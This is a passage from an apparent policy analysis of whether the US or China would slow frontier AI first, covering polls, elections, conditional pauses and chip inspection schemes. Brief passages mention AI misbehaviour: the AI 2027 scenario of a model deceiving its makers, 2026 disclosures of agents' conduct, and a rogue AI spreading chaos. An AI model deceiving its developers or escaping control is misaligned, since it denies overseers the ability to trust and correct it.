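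The party would probably react differently to a Chinese model that it could not control. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule, and Gallego suggested much the same in his question at the Senate hearing. Beijing has accepted large losses before to remove a political threat, as it did with Alibaba and the tutoring companies. If an AI system organised people or spread banned information, and the company could not correct it, officials might stop all work on similar systems. Ordinary political mistakes by a chatbot would lead only to more of the filtering that regulators already require.

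American officials have no close equivalent to this fear. They might decide that an AI laboratory is too powerful to be run privately, but they could respond by taking more control of its work and then speeding it up.

### Job losses

Both governments have so far responded to the threat of job losses by helping workers and restricting employers. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a map data collector whose employer automated the job with AI and ended the contract. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not treat the change as an unforeseeable event that released it from the contract.

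Decisions like this make it more expensive to replace people with AI in China, and they could slow adoption if courts apply the same reasoning widely. They don't stop a laboratory from training a better model. Beijing also wants companies to adopt AI, so it has a reason to keep such protections narrow.

History suggests that Chinese leaders can tolerate heavy job losses. More than 24 million workers in state companies had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, as China opened these companies to competition. The government did not stop the reforms. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* describes how it instead set up re-employment centres, gave tax breaks to companies that hired displaced workers, and introduced a minimum income for city residents. Youth unemployment is now close to 17%, so mass layoffs caused by AI would hit an already weak labour market. Even then, the government would probably try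 subsidies and hiring targets well before it restricted the training of AI models.

Washington's official measures have been milder. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for retraining and for a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work. That November, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Better figures could slow the industry only indirectly, by making it easier for American voters to blame AI companies for lost jobs and elect different politicians in response.

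### What do Americans and Chinese people want?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but many also want the United States to stay ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the AP-NORC poll in the table below. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) also asked about competition, while Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and speed. The Ipsos survey reported in Malay Mail (2026) asked people in both countries the same question.

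| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered US voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Ipsos, in Malay Mail | 20 March–3 April 2026; 23,532 adults in 32 countries | Do AI products and services make you excited? | Yes: 83% in China, 33% in the US |
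| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 US adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | How fast should AI develop, and does the US need to compete? | Slow down, but very few want to stop; most want to develop AI faster than China |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026; US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

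Poll results on slowing AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and racing China, four in five chose the careful approach. When CBS News let people support both a slower pace and competition, most supported both. A politician could use the first poll to defend a slowdown and the second to attack one that China did not match. People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast also have not had to consider what they might lose under a limit.

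The Chinese figures are hard to interpret, although they look like strong support for faster AI. Ipsos warns that its online samples in several countries, normally including China, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Asterisk's article also argues that many survey questions can't separate enthusiasm from fear of being left behind. It cites a result in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI while 49% believed it would replace jobs. The "last bus" of the title is the feeling that anyone who misses an opportunity will never get another, which the article traces to the layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who feels this way may welcome AI in a survey and still be relieved if the government slowed it down. People may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes so heavily.

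Questions about a pause avoid part of this problem. A 2023 open letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In a Chinese survey taken afterward, 27.4% of respondents supported such a pause. *Survey*, an Alignment Forum post about the views of elite Chinese students, compares this with 51% to 61% in American polls that asked similar questions. The wording and samples differed, and the results predate the accidents of 2026, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a pause was less popular in China.

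Public opinion also affects policy differently in the two countries. In the United States, it works through elections, ballot measures, lawsuits and members of Congress who want to keep their seats. Even a large majority can fail to get a law passed if voters care more about other issues or companies lobby hard against it. In China, officials watch online complaints and petitions for signs of unrest, and they can censor discussion while they decide what to do. Beijing sometimes gives way, as when it dropped most of its pandemic restrictions within weeks of the November 2022 protests, although the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. Public opinion would slow Chinese AI only if people were angry on that scale or leaders expected them to be.

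### Elections and new leaders

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 makes an American slowdown somewhat more likely. In an AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Pew found that 34% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The party that controls a chamber of Congress controls its committees, which can compel reluctant witnesses such as Altman to testify.

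Passing a law is much harder. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Peters' answer at the hearing also shows that some Democrats fear China as much as Republicans do. A narrow limit, such as the ban on recursive self-improvement that Casar wants, might pass as part of a budget or defence bill that Trump needs. Otherwise, Congress would probably have to wait for a serious accident or for a new president in January 2029.

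Trump does have a political reason to move before then. AP-NORC found that 67% of American adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and slightly under half called competing with China highly important. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI, so either could gain from a popular plan. But Trump can't run again, and he has blamed "very negative forces" for opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Republicans who hope to succeed him have more reason to respond to the polls, and Hawley has already moved away from the White House's position on liability.

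China has no election that could change its policy in this way. The party is due to hold its next congress in 2027, and Xi faces no term limit as president or party leader. A successor might be more cautious about AI or more ambitious, and nobody outside the leadership can say which. Xi could also change his mind. His speeches already contain the arguments he would need, and if he gave a clear instruction, ministries would start to act on it long before an American bill could become law.

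### Would a larger or smaller lead change either government's mind?

A larger American lead would make slowing safer, and in the formal model of Roussel and colleagues, a large enough lead can cause the leader to pause alone. Politicians would also have to believe that the lead exists. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although measured capabilities indicate the opposite. A president who proposed giving up some of the American lead would first have to convince the public that it existed.

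A bigger lead would not answer every official objection, either. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection depends on whether China pauses, so even a two-year lead would not answer it.

Washington has tried to protect America's lead in AI when it has seemed to shrink. Trump called DeepSeek's success in January 2025 a wake-up call for American industry. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models and reportedly considered action against Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress. They held back after American technology companies objected. If China caught up and stayed level, some officials might decide that the race was no longer worth its risks, but they would probably try spending more first.

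If China caught up with the United States, it would no longer fear that slowing down would leave it permanently behind. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Beijing regulates more when it feels strong, but a government that had just caught up might want to take the lead before it considered slowing down.

### Scenarios and exercises

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one of the most detailed attempts to imagine how both governments would behave. It was developed one period after another and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies. In the story, a leaked memo reveals that the leading American company's best model may be deceiving its makers, and a joint committee of officials and company executives has to decide whether to keep using it. The Americans slow down in one ending and race on in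 the other, and China does not slow first in either.

In 2024, the facilitators of another exercise, Intelligence Rising, reported that good outcomes in 43 games almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Neither exercise directly addresses which government would restrain its companies first, or gives a probability. The players and writers also choose what the characters believe about the danger, and those beliefs are a large part of what a forecast would have to predict.

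*AI 2027* gives a plausible account of how an American slowdown might begin. A warning from inside the leading company becomes public, and officials have to decide what to do while the model is still in use. The disclosures of 2026 followed a similar course up to that last step. The agents' conduct became public and Congress held a hearing, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already decided for themselves when to stop and restart training.

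## Can a conditional offer or an agreement spare either country from going first?

A joint agreement would spare both countries from going first, but the United States and China are not close to one. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious accidents, and to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these commitments limits what an AI company in either country may train or release. Without a joint agreement, a government could begin with small steps and see whether its rival copies them, or stop for a fixed time and resume if the rival does not stop too. It would still be going first, but it would lose less if the rival did not respond.

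### Ways round the problem

Under a joint agreement, both countries would slow on the same date and check on each other. Some people who are wary of slowing alone would accept this. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined. He said, "I think so," but added that coordination would be hard (Shapira, *Special Report*). If the race is a trust game, each country would want to keep such an agreement as long as it believed the other was keeping it.

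The two governments could prepare an agreement before either is willing to slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (March 2026) describes a plan to build the inspection system first and agree on a "red line" that would start the pause and "green lines" that would set out the safeguards needed to end it. This would save time after a serious accident, when frightened leaders might want to stop but would otherwise have no way to check on each other. The governments would still have to agree that someone had crossed the red line, and one whose own laboratory had crossed it would be tempted to deny it.

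In his 1962 book about the Cold War, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to start making concessions without an agreement. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, explains that more could follow, and invites the other to respond however it likes. It then carries out the concession on schedule, even if the other side hasn't responded. Each step is small enough that the country taking it can still defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first country retaliates just enough to restore the balance and leaves the offer open.

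President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months later, though they had been negotiating for years.

For AI, Washington might announce that American laboratories would wait 60 days before using each new model for research, and Beijing might respond by publishing its tests for loss of control. Each country has to be able to see the other's steps. Anyone can see that a company has not released a model, but it is much harder to see that it has stopped training one, so the steps that are easiest to see reveal the least about capability.

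Other policies can also make a friendly gesture less convincing. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to chips. Because Chinese companies stood to lose rented chips, Chinese officials would have had trouble seeing an American offer to slow down as a concession.

A conditional pause is a bigger first step, but it has a time limit. Suppose American laboratories stopped for three months and China ignored them. If copying American work closed half the gap, as in the earlier example, the American lead would fall from 6.5 months to five. If Chinese companies kept up their full speed without new American models to copy, it would fall to 3.5 months. Washington could therefore estimate its maximum loss in advance, as long as Chinese progress did not suddenly accelerate.

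The time limit also gives China a reason to stall. Its best response might be to negotiate politely, train at full speed for three months and agree to stop on the last day. To prevent this, Washington could demand an early concession, such as a visit to a large data centre in the first month, and resume at once if Beijing refused.

China could make the same offer, but it would have less bargaining power. If it stopped its companies from training models and copying American ones for three months, they would fall another three months behind. Its threat to resume would not worry American laboratories much, because their closest competitors are each other. An American threat to resume is stronger, because resuming would end China's best opportunity to catch up.

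### Alexander and Irving on stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for the view that people, companies and countries should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what to do if the race continues. The essay is mostly about worried companies and their employees, but it also applies the term to countries, using the example of a future United States that restricts AI even though it expects China to keep racing.

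Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the rest of his argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Without a global pause, Alexander thinks the world's best hope is that the companies most concerned about safety are ahead and know how to use their lead. He argues that employees who quit and companies that stop make this fallback less likely to work. He gives a really good version of it at least a 90% chance of success, and puts the overall risk of doom at 25%.

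The fallback, which Alexander calls Plan C, requires careful companies to race. They would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, work on making it safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtook them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate the world with AI, since in both plans people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to stay ahead of the bad guys. Beijing probably wouldn't distinguish between the two plans either.

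Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks it is wild to expect one side to solve the safety problem alone with a lead of six to 12 months. Lifland has the same doubt about Amodei's plan, and it is a strong objection to any fallback that depends on the current American lead. If Alexander's 90% is roughly right, though, a worried American government would have less reason to stop first.

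Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander's essay on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause and admits this deep in the essay. In the version Irving defends, a leading laboratory announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller experiments on capabilities too. Its researchers keep their jobs and move to safety work and products. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the laboratory resumes training.

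This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the careful company keeps its staff, income and ability to race later, and so gives up only some of its lead. Irving also thinks one company can pause more easily than several can together, because it can define the pause around its own teams and projects. Over time it could work with other companies and countries to make the definition stricter and easier for them to adopt.

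Irving does not claim that companies would accept a conditional pause more readily than an unconditional one. Besides stopping, a company that pauses conditionally has to promise to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. A company might also resume too early because it mistook a rival's release of a model trained months before for a refusal to pause.

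Some of this applies to governments too. A time limit caps a country's losses as it does a company's. Governments are also more used than companies to acting on uncertain evidence about rivals, because they have intelligence agencies. They can still be badly wrong, as the United States was for nearly 20 years about the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme.

A government would find it harder to define a pause than a single company would. It would need a rule that fits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and everyone else, is hard to evade, and lets the other country check compliance. But a national rule would achieve more. If one American company stops, another a few weeks behind can take its place, whereas if they all stop, the nearest replacement is months behind and in China. That is good for safety while the lead lasts, but it makes the decision to resume much more political.

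Pausing early also has a drawback under either version. A month of lead may be worth more later, when AI systems are closer to dangerous capabilities and researchers know better what to test for. A country that uses up three months of its lead on a failed offer in 2027 won't have them in 2028. Saving the lead is pointless, though, if China catches up anyway.

Lifland proposes a version for the United States as a whole. The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Communist Party seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and would try to slow China down as well.

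Amodei wants tighter chip controls from the beginning, while Lifland describes trying to slow China only after talks fail. Waiting gives Beijing less reason to see the offer as containment, but it leaves China with more computing power if the talks fail. Like any American offer before 2029, Lifland's also has to overcome Trump's refusal to slow down at all.

### Why do people answer a mutual proposal as if it were unilateral?

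In a dialogue from March, Alexander makes fun of this habit. A supporter proposes a transparent, enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally. When the supporter offers to discuss whether China would agree, whether it would cheat, or what a pause would cost the economy, the opponent repeats that answer each time.

Leading advocates of a pause say they want a joint one. The activist group PauseAI says it primarily wants an international treaty, which China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a halt, writes that he does not want one country to stop alone and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

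The complaint is fair to these three people, but the dialogue's claim that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" later became harder to defend. By autumn Alexander was himself arguing against people who wanted one, and by December Lifland was recommending that the United States stop first, subject to conditions. Mowshowitz thinks that support for an unconditional unilateral pause is rare and that even a weaker version is a minority position.

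Opponents also have a better argument than the one Alexander gives them. *contra leicht on ai pauses* summarises and disputes the critic Leicht's view that any pause actually won by campaigners would be "second best". Congress can pass a law without waiting for China, so a campaign for a joint pause might lead only the United States to pause. Leicht also expects such a law to omit important parts of a good plan, such as export controls.

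A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The United States would be restraining itself unilaterally, although the export limits might slow other countries too. A voter who hears about a pause from Sanders would be right to think that the United States might go first.

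### What would inspectors have to check?

Under an agreement without inspections, each government would have to trust a rival that has strong reasons to cheat. Plan A, one of the international deals that Lifland recommends, addresses this problem in detail. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from July 2026, lists its main requirements. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish the size of their training runs and be able to prove which code they were running. Eventually, software in the chips would let either China or the United States halt them at any time.

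Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of computing power falls by about 30% a year, so a 3% increase would cancel only about a month of that decline. The security risks seem more serious than the cost. Beijing is keeping out Nvidia chips because it does not want to depend on the United States, so it would be reluctant to let Washington switch off its data centres. The Pentagon would be just as reluctant to let Beijing switch off American ones.

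Inspectors would first need a reliable count of the chips. They could compare factories' production records with what buyers declare and then visit the data centres. But IFP estimates that about a fifth of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips, and a company that declared them would be admitting to a breach of American export controls. An accurate count would therefore probably require an amnesty. China would also have to show American inspectors how many working chips its factories produce, which American officials would like to know when they design export controls.

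Large training runs are hard to hide. At typical efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations, about five times as large as China's largest so far, would take around 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days. The chips would use roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size, although they couldn't show what the chips were doing. A company could make detection harder by spreading the work over several smaller sites.

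Once the chips are registered, inspectors can check a random sample instead of all of them. If 1% of the registered chips were being used for a forbidden run and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one of those chips. They would also need tamper-proof records of what each chip had been doing. Sampling would not detect chips that were never registered.

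To make a declared training run checkable, the developer could save its code, its data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors could then repeat a randomly chosen part of the run to see whether they got the same result. This would catch a company that had lied about the size or purpose of that run. But it would also give inspectors access to secrets valuable to a rival, so they would have to work on secure computers that both governments trusted. No such arrangement exists between the United States and China.

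A newer proposal relies less on inspecting records. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere suggested a pause of perhaps ten years, enforced through the design of AI chips. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan for manufacturers to replace chips that can train frontier models with "inference-only" ones. These would run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations needed for training. Manufacturers could also design them to run only approved models.

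People could keep using AI during such a pause, which would make it easier to accept than a ban on data centres. A few companies dominate important parts of the chip supply chain, so governments would also have fewer factories to supervise. But laboratories would keep the training chips they already own, and they could use the new chips to generate large amounts of training data unless the approval system prevented it. Beijing would also have to enforce the rule on China's own chip makers.

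AI research done by AI is the hardest activity to check. An agent writing code for a customer uses the same chips in much the same way as an agent designing its successor. Inspectors could tell them apart only by reading the agents' work, including the company's most valuable research. Small experiments and better training methods are also easy to hide, and they make every remaining chip more useful.

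Chinese and American experts come closest to agreeing on a limit on self-improving AI. A ceiling on the size of training runs would be much easier to verify than that limit, but Washington would probably refuse it because it would bind American companies first.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI, think an "AI Chernobyl" could change the politics before the technology to verify a pause is ready. They imagine a blackout that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. They expect Trump to meet Xi directly after such a disaster. But according to Shapira, in *AI Chernobyl Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says no technology could yet confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

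He also thinks a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. But presidents can make political agreements without the Senate, and the American and Russian halts to nuclear tests have lasted more than 30 years without a binding treaty. Unlike most nuclear explosions, though, training runs can't be detected from far away.

Free Beacon also objects to treaties, arguing that five countries had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty began and four more have built them since. The article credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with preventing a wider spread. This record is a better argument against a worldwide AI treaty than against a bilateral one, which the United States and China could start by themselves. But neither country can rely on a stronger ally to protect it if the other cheats.

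### What have the two governments agreed?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also spoke of developing military AI prudently. Neither the Geneva talks nor the Lima statement placed restrictions on companies.

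At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi planned new government boards for trade and investment, but the summit produced no known limit on AI companies. At their next summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling serious AI incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to an Express Tribune headline (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

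The White House gave no date for opening the incident channel and did not say which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The leaders were more specific about trade, where their officials had agreed to recommend better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries had begun the work by "establishing a new dialogue". He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not describe a session that had taken place, and neither government seems to have published an account of one by early December. Exchanging testing methods could help the two countries later, since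 they can't agree on a red line for dangerous models without agreeing on how to test for it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed the same day that nobody can win a nuclear war.

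The promise Bessent described is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean a commander who studies each target or one who approves a long list in a few seconds. Less than two months earlier, Defence Secretary Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Even a strict promise would govern how armed forces use AI without slowing the companies that build it.

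Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said American laboratories had to stay ahead because they were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he defended the new limits on chips.

The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after the meeting could go further, but he has not said what they are. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would probably rule out a long pause, which could easily cost investors that much, but it might allow shared tests or a limit on a few dangerous systems.

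Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* quotes him and several other experts, who expect the countries to focus on notifying each other of incidents. Kyle Chan gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

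The incident channel may be the first of these agreements to require anything from AI companies. Paul Triolo, who advises businesses on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems for large companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for warning each other. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would help little if companies waited as long to report an incident as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.
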